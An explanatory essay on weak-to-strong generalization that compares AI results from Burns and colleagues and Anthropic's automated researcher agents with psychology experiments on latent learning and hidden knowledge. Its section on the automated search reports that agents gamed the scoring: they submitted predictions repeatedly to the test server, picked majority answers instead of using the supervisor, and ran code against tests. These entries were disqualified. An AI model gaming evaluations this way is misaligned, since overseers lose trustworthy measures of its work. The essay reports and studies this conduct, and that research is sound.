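# Does weak supervision elicit latent knowledge or teach new behavior?

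## What weak supervision is and why its gains need explaining

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels that contain mistakes. The labels may come from hurried annotators, crude rules, or a model that is not very good at the task. AI safety researchers care most about the case where the source of the labels is less capable than the model that learns from them. The stronger model often becomes more accurate than the source, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. This may happen because the labels draw out something the stronger model already knew, or the model may learn the task from the labels and surpass the source's accuracy for some other reason.

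Developers train modern language models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behavior they want. Much fine-tuning relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.

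That works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when raters no longer can. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether such code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

Human review is already declining in ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers one company where AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes. The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers ran short of time, but the figures do not mean that they had stopped understanding the code, which is the harder problem Burns and colleagues had in mind.

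The harder problem is awkward to study directly, because if people cannot judge the answers, they cannot score the experiment either. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks where the researchers had the correct answers.

### The 2023 experiment

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the supervisor. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half, using correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
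2. Produce the weak labels. The supervisor answers the questions in the second half. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
3. Train the student. The researchers fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student, and it never trains on a correct label for the task.
4. Find the ceiling. They fine-tuned the same large pretrained model again, this time on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

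The amount by which the student beats its supervisor on fresh test questions is the weak-to-strong gain. A gain of five points means one thing when the ceiling is six points above the supervisor and another when it is forty points above, so Burns and colleagues divided the gain by the room available. They called the result the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

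If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

Because PGR is a ratio, it can rank students differently than accuracy does. In a side experiment on image classification by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of test images correctly. One student trained on its labels reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. A second student, built on a stronger pretrained model, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The second student was more accurate and gained nearly twice as many points over the supervisor, but its PGR was lower.

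The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 public language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students almost always beat their supervisors. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

The results were less tidy on chess puzzles, where the models had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. This is hard to explain if weak supervision simply draws out knowledge the student already has, since the larger models presumably knew more chess.

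The results were worst on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to real alignment practice. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling differed from the language tasks.

They also tried to improve on plain fine-tuning, and their best-known fix is the auxiliary confidence loss. (A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce.) Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's prediction toward the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it toward a mixture:

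target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.9. If the student's answer rounds to 1 and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training toward this target keeps the student close to its original answer and in disagreement with the supervisor, whereas plain fine-tuning would pull it toward 0.3.

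On the language tasks, this change raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. The method also uses a little outside information, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which matches how they had balanced the datasets. This made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few settings.

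Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to push the student toward what it already knows. The jump in PGR is consistent with that aim but doesn't prove the loss works that way. By the time α reaches full strength, the student has spent a fifth of its training learning from weak labels, so its "own" answers reflect those labels as well as its pretraining.

Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate-sized models improved chess results, and extra training on the text of the chatbot replies, without preference labels, improved reward modeling. No single method worked on all three tasks. Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons the results may be too optimistic. Their student models may have seen versions of the language tasks in pretraining text, and future models may be much better at imitating a human supervisor, errors included, than these students were at imitating a small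 model.

### Anthropic's automated search

By 2026 researchers had delegated the search for better methods to AI. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each copy, or agent, proposed a training method, wrote the code, ran the experiment and decided what to try next. The agents shared findings and code with one another. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because agents without one soon settled on the same few ideas.

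The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, both small models with public weights. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours) and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 needs some discounting because agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a tuning set. The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to math problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The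 second method scored 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust the settings for the new tasks, but not the methods.

A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. The method records which reply the untrained student prefers under several phrasings of the question, estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, and combines the two into corrected labels for the student to train on. It had scored 0.78 with the Qwen models, but the untrained Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompting was at fault, since they only had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

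The second method's failure on code looks similar. It relied heavily on the untrained student's answers, which were much weaker on code than on math. Both failures are what one would expect if these methods draw on knowledge already in the student and fail where that knowledge is missing or hard to reach. This is only a hint, because the tasks and models differ in many other ways. The agents also reached 0.68 with a method that doesn't use the untrained student's answers at all, but trains first on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about and then on all of them.

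Some of the agents' other high scores came from neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the supervisor and had the student always pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Tougher test questions would not have exposed all such tricks, since Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the math and coding data kept their high PGR on separate tests. Those tests used math problems from a different source and harder coding problems from the original source.

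In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up in which agents looked for training that reduces ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is weak-to-strong supervision in a looser sense, because Sonnet 5 designed the training instead of supplying flawed labels. The 65% is not a PGR, because it is measured against a perfect score instead of the score the same model reaches when trained on correct answers.

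### Elicitation, teaching and the limits of PGR

Burns and colleagues gave a reason to expect weak-to-strong gains. They argued that a pretrained model able to write complicated code should already have a good sense of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then needs only "to elicit what the strong model already knows", rather than teach it a new ability.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns the student's state before weak training, and all three scores in the PGR formula are measured after fine-tuning. In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 85%. Without fine-tuning, the student might have scored 75% with a simple prompt, in which case the weak labels added nothing. It might instead have scored 50%, the same as chance, either because it had the relevant knowledge and did not use it or because it lacked that knowledge.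 PGR is 0.6 in all three cases. In the chess results, some students trained by very weak supervisors even scored below the same model without any fine-tuning.

A related problem is that the ceiling may overstate what the strong model already knew. Burns and colleagues say that the ceiling should correspond, intuitively, to everything the strong model knows. But they measure it after training the model on correct labels, from which it can learn new things. An 85% ceiling may therefore include abilities the model gained from that training.

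Gains can appear even when the student has no latent knowledge to elicit. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyze a student with random features and no pretraining that still beats its teacher if training stops at the right time. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out three routes to a gain in simplified mathematical models. Two involve regularization, which limits how much a model fits accidents of the data. The student's training can make up for too little regularization in the teacher's, which requires nothing the student learned earlier, or the student's regularization can suit the task better than the teacher's did. In the third route, the student uses features from broader pretraining to learn the hard parts of the task. A student might also average away its teacher's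 random errors, or combine the teacher's knowledge with its own.

Telling elicitation from teaching requires definitions that do not depend on the size of the gain. Elicitation is training or prompting that makes a model use knowledge it already had. Teaching is training that gives a model task knowledge it did not have. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but does not show in its ordinary outputs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, where elicitation surfaces structure that was present but not readily accessible, and teaching encodes structure that the model lacked. They note that both can raise accuracy from the same starting score, since a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one in the model's outputs.

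Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more behavioral criterion, based on which outputs the model could practically produce before training, given a finite budget of attempts. They count training as elicitation if it makes those outputs more frequent, and as creation if it brings new outputs within reach. The budget is necessary because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. A correct proof that turns up once in a thousand attempts is within reach with a budget of ten thousand attempts but not with a budget of ten.

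This works well for long answers but is less helpful for the yes-or-no questions in much weak-to-strong research, because any model can get a single question right by guessing. For those, it is more useful to ask whether the model, before training on any weak labels, already contained information that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions.

One training run can also both elicit latent knowledge and teach new behavior. Suppose the task is to mark film reviews 1 or 0. A pretrained student can very likely tell praise from complaint already, so it only needs to learn from the labels that 1 means praise. If 1 instead marks reviews that meet a studio's private rule, which never appeared in the pretraining text, the student has to learn the rule itself from the labels.

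The difference matters for trust because people will most want to rely on a strong student where they cannot check its answers. If weak labels elicited knowledge the student already had, that knowledge may let it correctly answer questions its supervisor gets wrong. If the labels taught it the task, there is much less reason to expect good answers beyond the supervisor's competence, and the student may well have learned the supervisor's consistent mistakes too.

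## How psychology separates having knowledge from showing it

Long before language models existed, psychologists had to tell missing knowledge from unused knowledge in animals and people. They do this by separating learning from performance. Learning is a change in what an animal or person knows. Performance is what the animal or person does on a particular occasion, which also depends on factors such as hunger, fatigue, fear and the wording of the question.

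Psychologists can't observe knowledge directly, so they can't separate having it from showing it with a single test score. They take two measures of the same knowledge, or repeat one measure under different conditions, and look for a dissociation, which is a result in which two measures disagree or respond differently to the same change.

### Rats that explored without food

Early behaviorists equated learning with changes in behavior, and many thought reward produced it. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this on hungry rats in a maze with 14 choice points. Each rat ran the maze once a day for 17 days while the researchers counted its wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, a second group never did, and a third group found food only from day 11 onward.

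The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. The rats that never found any improved only slightly, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the data. The third group did about as badly as the unfed rats for ten days, and then its errors fell abruptly. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, another textbook summary, reports that on day 12 these rats did as well as those that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that they went on to do better.

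The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so day 12 was the first run it could affect. The always-fed rats had needed many rewarded runs to reach the same level. It is hard to see how the third group could have learned the whole maze from one rewarded run, so they must have learned much of it in the first ten days, when their errors gave little sign of it. Tolman called this latent learning and proposed that reward mainly affects whether an animal uses what it has learned.

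Textbooks often draw a second, less certain conclusion from the experiment, that animals can learn without any reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, counts presenting this as beyond doubt among the textbooks' persistent errors. The unfed rats improved a little, and something other than food, such as getting out of the maze, may have rewarded them. The first conclusion, that the rats had learned before they showed it, holds whatever caused them to learn.

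Performance can also get worse without any loss of knowledge. In an experiment Ormrod describes, some rats ran a maze for bran mash, a favorite food, and others ran it for sunflower seeds. The bran-mash rats ran faster. When the experimenter switched them to seeds on the tenth day, they slowed until they ran more slowly than the rats that had received seeds all along, though they presumably still remembered the maze.

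A new test can also show what kind of knowledge produced the earlier performance. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by one route, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. If the rats had learned only a series of movements, they should have picked an alley next to the blocked one, but few did. They most often chose an alley that led more directly toward where the food had been, which suggests that they had learned its location.

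### Trials without reward

Tolman's rats showed what they knew once food appeared. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) found that reward can also hide knowledge. They trained 14 thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone, the target, and to hold back after another, the foil. Partway through a day's training, they removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials, so licking could earn no water, and recorded whether the mice licked anyway.

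Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice behaved as follows:

| | Licked after the target | Licked after the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Tube present | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Tube absent | 92.8% | 18.7% |

The mice seemed hardly to know the rule with the tube in place, but followed it well without the tube. Their d′, a standard measure of discrimination that is zero when an animal responds equally often to both tones, was 0.40 just before the tube was removed, 2.46 while it was gone and 0.53 after it came back. The drop to 0.53 rules out the possibility that the mice simply learned the rule during the reward-free block.

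The effect also depended on earlier training. In the first 500 trials the mice could not tell the tones apart with or without the tube, so removing it didn't produce good performance by itself. On reward-free trials the mice reached expert level after an average of 1,765 trials of training, compared with 4,728 on rewarded trials. Individual mice also differed much less on reward-free trials, needing between 1,348 and 2,332 trials of training, compared with between 2,187 and 8,838 on rewarded trials. Most of the apparent difference between quick and slow learners was therefore in how soon they showed what they had learned.

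Mice might lick after both tones because indiscriminate licking earned the most water early in training, by the researchers' calculation. They might also lick impulsively, since they responded faster when reward was available.

The tube itself might have tempted the mice to lick, so Kuchibhotla and colleagues ran a version in which mice pressed a lever and the tube appeared only briefly to deliver water. Responses to the foil still fell, from 80% to 37.5%. They found similar gaps in two ferrets and in freely moving rats. In one rat experiment, a tone meant that food was coming unless a light had preceded it. On rewarded trials, rats spent 61% of the test period at the food cup after the tone alone and 50% after the light and tone. On trials without food, they spent 70% and 31% of the period there, respectively.

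A human version of the experiment suggests a less interesting explanation. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues, 2022), 60 volunteers learned which of 12 unfamiliar shapes called for a button press. Correct presses won money and wrong ones lost it. In five blocks without feedback, d′ rose by 0.47 on average, roughly as expected from the animal studies. But the volunteers also pressed less often for both kinds of shape, with correct presses falling by 8 percentage points and wrong ones by 15.

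Kurtenbach and colleagues then fitted several mathematical models of learning to the responses. In the best one, without feedback, people became less inclined to press at all and used what they had learned no better than before. This general caution can improve the score because, when someone presses for nearly every correct shape, a slightly weaker urge to press changes few of those responses but more of the responses to shapes the person is less sure about.

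Caution alone explains the mice's behavior less well. Their odds of licking after the foil fell about nineteenfold, from 4.4 to 1 to 0.23 to 1. If their odds of licking after the target had fallen by the same factor, they would have licked after it only about 54% of the time, instead of 92.8%. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but modeling by Kuchibhotla and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A simple shift in the threshold for licking fitted their data worse than a change in how strongly learned inhibition held the animals back. In both models, the animals' knowledge of the tones stayed the same between the two kinds of trial.

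Even a reward-free trial doesn't measure knowledge alone, because it still depends on an action the animal learned while reward was available, as *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) points out. The paper also recommends measuring more than whether the mouse licks. Mice start to hesitate before licking after the foil well before they stop licking after it, so the delay is an earlier sign of learning.

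In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the basis of this gap in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. They used eight mice genetically modified so that light could silence this area. They silenced it on 90% of rewarded trials and left it working on the other 10% and on all reward-free trials.

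Silencing the cortex with light slowed the mice's learning. Their poor performance while the light was on could have meant only that they couldn't use what they had learned, but they also did worse than normal mice on reward-free trials, when the cortex was working. The light had less and less effect as the mice became expert, and silencing had no measurable effect in four other mice that had already mastered the task without it.

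Drieu and colleagues also recorded from individual neurons. Within 40 correct licks, one group of 155 neurons began to respond late in the trial. These neurons responded even when the researchers withheld the water, but not when the mouse heard the target and failed to lick. The researchers concluded that the neurons signaled a prediction of reward. When they silenced the cortex just after a lick, too late to affect that lick, the mice learned more slowly.

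The same signal helped the researchers sort the animals' errors. If the signal was present when a mouse licked after the foil, the mouse presumably expected water and had the rule wrong. These errors were most common early in training and became rare, although the mice kept making errors of other kinds. In the OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), an announcement from Johns Hopkins University, the researchers describe the later errors as experiments by animals that already knew the rule. The recordings can suggest that a mouse licked without expecting water, but not why. The scientific paper lists exploration, impulsivity and loss of interest in the task as possible causes.

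Learning can also continue after performance has stopped improving. *Do Mice Grok* (Kumar, 2025) found signs of this in the sensory cortex of mice that kept training long after they had mastered a task, even though their behavior did not change.

### Memories that need a cue or a second lesson

Human memory shows a similar gap, which a reminder can often close. In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had high-school students study lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged under category names. Under "professions", a student might see "engineer" and "lawyer". Afterward some students wrote down every word they could remember on a blank sheet. Others did the same with the category names in front of them.

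The students with category names recalled more words, and the advantage was greatest for long lists with few words in each category. On lists of 48 words from 48 categories, they recalled nearly twice as many. When the other students later received the category names, they recalled words they had just missed. Tulving and Pearlstone called a word available if it was still in memory and accessible if the person could retrieve it with the cues at hand, so recall on a blank sheet measured only which words were accessible.

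Some of the extra words could have been guesses, because "professions" suggests "lawyer" even to someone who never saw the list. Measuring how much the cue helped people remember requires an estimate of how often they would name the words without having studied them.

A person's surroundings can act as a cue too. The Transmitter's *Learning or performance*, an essay on memory research, describes a 1970s experiment in which divers learned lists of words either on land or underwater. They recalled far more when tested where they had learned the list. The essay also reports a similar result in rats that learned to fear a sound while a drug suppressed a small region deep in the brain. The next day, they seemed to have forgotten much of that fear without the drug but remembered it normally with the drug, so the poor result came from the mismatch in brain state between training and test.

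Sometimes no cue brings a memory back, but the person relearns the material faster than they learned it the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this in the 1880s to measure his own memory. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited, and then learned the same lists again. He called the reduction in effort savings:

savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

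If a list took 20 minutes to learn the first time and 13 minutes to relearn a day later, the savings are 7/20, or 35%. Ebbinghaus measured savings of 58% after about 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month.

Savings in relearning can reveal knowledge that neither free recall nor recognition would detect. But they show only that earlier learning made later learning easier, and this benefit may not be specific to the list being relearned. Someone who has memorized fifty lists is probably better at memorizing lists in general. Relearning should therefore be compared with learning a new list of the same difficulty, by the same person at the same stage of practice.

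The Transmitter also describes experiments on rabbits in which Richard Thompson and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the brain. A rabbit that hears a tone before each puff of air to the eye learns to blink at the tone. Thompson's team suspected that the memory was stored in either the interpositus nucleus, in the cerebellum, or the red nucleus, in the midbrain. Shutting down either region during training prevented the learned blink but not the blink at the puff itself, so both groups of rabbits appeared to have learned equally little.

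The researchers then stopped the drug and continued the training. Rabbits whose interpositus nucleus had been inactive learned at the same rate as rabbits that had never trained, showing no benefit from the earlier sessions. Rabbits whose red nucleus had been inactive blinked at the tone on the first trial, so they had learned the task normally even though they had made no learned blinks while on the drug.

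### Knowing without being able to say

In other experiments, people do well on a task but can't explain how, or even deny knowing anything about it. In an early example from 1967, Arthur Reber asked students to memorize short strings of letters, such as TPTS. He didn't tell them that a set of rules, which he called an artificial grammar, determined which letters could follow which. Afterward he told the students that rules existed and asked them to judge which new strings obeyed the rules. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but they could say little about the rules.

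The serial reaction time task measures such knowledge by how quickly people respond. A light appears at one of four positions, and the person presses the matching key as quickly as possible. The positions follow a repeating sequence, but the person does not know this. In 1987 Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer found that people became faster on a repeating sequence than on a random one. So did patients with amnesia from Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, even though they did not notice the repetition.

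Faster key presses don't show exactly how much a person has learned. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* notes that researchers still debate whether speed on this task reflects how much knowledge people acquire, how much they express, or both. One remedy is to ask people afterward to produce the sequence themselves. In a version Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans introduced in 2001, people first try to reproduce the sequence and then try to avoid it. Someone who keeps producing parts of the sequence while trying to avoid it has knowledge they can't fully control.

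Instructions can also change how much of their knowledge people show. In *Speed and accuracy instructions affect two aspects of skill learning differently*, one group practiced a sequence task with instructions to be fast and another with instructions to be accurate. During practice, the fast group seemed to learn more about which positions were likely to come next. After a short break, both groups took the same test with instructions to care equally about speed and accuracy, and the difference disappeared.

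Direct and indirect tests can give different results even when the same people take both. In *Visual statistical learning in children and young adults*, people saw images in recurring groups of three and later tried to complete the groups. Forty-five of them did no better than chance. But on a separate response-time task, the same 45 people responded faster to a target image when it was third in its group, and so predictable from the first two (429 milliseconds), than when it was first or second (467 to 472 milliseconds). They had learned the groups but could not use that knowledge when asked for it directly.

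Blindsight is a more dramatic case, in which some people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things in a part of their field of view where they report seeing nothing. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost sight on the left side after surgery to remove a malformation of blood vessels. They asked D.B. to guess where a spot of light was, or whether a line was vertical or horizontal. D.B. insisted that these were only guesses, but they were right far more often than chance would predict. Critics object that such patients may have faint vision that they are too cautious to report, just as Reber's students may have known more about the rules than his questions brought out.

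The response that experimenters choose to measure can mislead them even when awareness is not at issue. Moore and Kuchibhotla give the example of infants, who rarely reach for a hidden object before they are about eight months old. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that younger infants do not know that a hidden object still exists. Later experimenters hid an object behind a screen, then lifted the screen to show that the object had vanished. Five-month-old infants looked longer than usual, as they do at surprising events. They apparently knew that a hidden object still exists but lacked the coordination to reach for it.

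### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar-sounding distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of the language, which is affected by slips, distractions and limits of memory. English grammar permits "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", but most listeners lose track of who did what. Chomsky attributed this to limited memory, not to a gap in their knowledge of English. The distinction between learning and performance concerns change over time, such as whether a particular rat has learned a particular maze yet and whether its behavior shows it. Competence is an idealized description of a whole system of knowledge, much of which Chomsky thought innate, and it leaves open when or how a speaker acquired any given part. The question about weak supervision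 is closer to the one about the rat, because it concerns what a particular model knew before a particular round of training.

### What each design allows one to infer

Most of these experiments keep the subject's knowledge as constant as possible and change the incentive, the cue or the form of the answer. Relearning experiments are different because the test itself provides more training, as fine-tuning does for a model. They can show that earlier learning made later learning faster, but a subject who relearns quickly might have been unable to use the old knowledge without the extra training.

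| What varies | Examples | What a difference allows one to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Food from day 11; trials without the water tube | The animal already had the knowledge, if the change came too quickly for new learning and general caution or eagerness can't explain it |
| Cue | Category names; learning and recalling in the same place | Memory held information that the first test did not reach, once one allows for guessing |
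| Relearning | Ebbinghaus's syllables; Thompson's rabbits | Earlier training left a lasting trace, if new material of equal difficulty takes longer to learn |
| Form of report | Judging letter strings; key-press speed; forced guesses; looking time | Information guides one kind of response and is missing from another |

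## What counts as a valid demonstration of hidden knowledge

Two measures can disagree even when no knowledge is hidden, because one of them may test the wrong knowledge or be too crude to detect the right knowledge. Psychologists have argued over such errors for decades in research on implicit learning, which is learning without being aware of what one has learned. Reber's letter strings and the repeating light sequences are standard tasks in this field.

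Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning and proposed two criteria for doing so. The information criterion requires experimenters to test awareness of the same information that produces the good performance. The sensitivity criterion requires a test that can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Both criteria apply to language models if one replaces the awareness test with whatever measure seems to show that the model lacks the knowledge.

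### Testing for the wrong knowledge

In a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. Trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. With practice people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the researchers changed the rules. Yet nobody could report even one complete pattern of those four positions and the seventh.

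Participants didn't need a complete pattern to become faster because, as Shanks and St. John point out, trial 6 was informative on its own. If the target had just been in quadrant A, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. Someone who noticed only this would have responded faster, but Lewicki and colleagues would have counted them as unaware even if they could describe the regularity accurately.

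The same problem affects Reber's conclusion that people unconsciously abstract the rules of an artificial grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people merely learn which letters can stand next to each other. They had some volunteers study 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Others studied only pairs of adjacent letters from those strings, such as XV and RX, so they could not learn any longer sequences.

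All the volunteers then judged whether new strings were grammatical. Those who had studied whole strings judged about 62% correctly, and those who had studied pairs judged 57% correctly. But 16 of the 100 test strings broke the rules only by starting with the wrong letter, and nobody could learn from isolated pairs which letters can start a string. On the other 84 strings, the scores were 59.3% for whole strings and 61.0% for pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

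In a second experiment, all the trained volunteers studied whole strings. They rejected strings with an illegal pair 19.6 percentage points more often than grammatical strings. When every pair was legal but one was in the wrong place, the difference was only 7.0 points. This was still better than chance, so they knew slightly more than a list of pairs.

A third experiment tested whether people were aware of the pairs. Volunteers studied the strings, then rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to predict grammar judgments, assuming that people reject any string containing a pair they don't recognize. The predicted difference in rejection rates was 18.9 points, close to the 17.2 points in the first experiment. People could not state the grammar, but they could recognize the pairs, and that knowledge seems to have produced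 most of their correct answers.

Researchers can easily repeat this mistake with a language model. The model may separate true statements from false ones by their wording. If so, a researcher who looks for the factual knowledge behind this ability is looking for something the model did not use.

### Measures of unequal sensitivity

A test can target the right knowledge and still fail to detect it. Shanks and St. John describe two ways to meet the sensitivity criterion. Researchers can show that their awareness test detects all the relevant knowledge, which is very hard, or they can make it at least as sensitive as the performance test. The practical way to match sensitivity is to keep the two tests as similar as possible and change only the instructions. Lewicki's tests differed in more than their instructions. People showed their learning at a keyboard, in front of the familiar screen and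 at a brisk pace, but had to describe it without those cues.

A task called contextual cueing shows how much sensitivity matters. People search for a letter T among many Ls. Some displays recur, and people gradually get faster at finding the T in those. Afterward the researchers mix recurring displays with new ones and ask which look familiar. If people can't tell them apart, researchers usually conclude that they learned the displays unconsciously.

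Suppose that 16 people take part, and each has learned only 2 of the 12 recurring displays. They know these two consciously. On the recognition test they call both familiar and guess on the rest, so on average they call 7 of the 12 recurring displays familiar (58.3%) and 6 of 12 new ones (50%). The search times come from hundreds of trials and are much less noisy:

| | Average effect | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Standard error with 16 people | Effect ÷ standard error |
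|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 50 ms faster | 40 ms | 10 ms | 5.0 |
| Recognition | 8.3 points | 19.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.7 |

With 16 people, an effect must be about 2.1 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant. The search-time effect easily meets this threshold, but the recognition effect would miss it in roughly two out of three experiments. In those experiments, the researchers would report learning without awareness, even though both effects came from the same two displays, which people consciously knew.

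The recognition figures follow a simulation in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015), which also reviewed 73 studies of contextual cueing. In these studies, 78.5% of the awareness tests found no significant awareness, but the other 21.5% is more than the 5% or so expected at most if participants had only been guessing. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations. The typical test had 16 participants, which gives about a 21% chance of detecting an effect that size, and an 80% chance would require 84 participants.

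Vadillo and colleagues did not show that all contextual cueing is conscious. In a separate analysis that compared the evidence for and against awareness, most individual results favored no awareness, but none did so strongly, while several strongly supported awareness.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analyzing only participants who score at or below chance on the awareness test. Vadillo and colleagues use a simulation to show why this fails. In their model, a single quantity, memory strength, determines both the awareness score and how much faster a participant finds the T in recurring displays, with independent noise added to each. The simulated participants found the T about 100 milliseconds faster in recurring displays, and those who scored at or below chance on awareness were still about 70 milliseconds faster. These participants were classed as "unaware" largely because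 noise had lowered their awareness scores. Researchers would make the same mistake if they selected the questions a language model answered incorrectly, found that a second measure gave the right answer to many of them, and took this alone as proof of hidden knowledge.

### Learning during the test

People can also learn what they need from the test itself. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed patients with amnesia dot patterns that were all distorted versions of one prototype. The patients were poor at recognizing patterns they had seen, but they judged almost as well as other people whether new patterns belonged to the same category. A later patient, E.P., scored 61.1% on these category judgments and no better than chance on recognition. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain stores categories separately from memories of particular items.

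In *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, Palmeri and Flanery (1999) gave the same tests to college students who had studied no patterns but were told that some had flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The students' recognition was at chance, but they got 60.4% of the category judgments right, close to the amnesic patients' 59.9%. The test patterns that belonged to the category resembled one another and the others were random, so anyone paying attention could work out the category during the test.

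A control group is informative only if it approaches the test the way the trained group does. Knowlton and Squire had also tested untrained people, who scored at chance. But the researchers had only asked them to imagine having seen patterns, which may have made them doubt that the task was possible, and they tended to reject every pattern.

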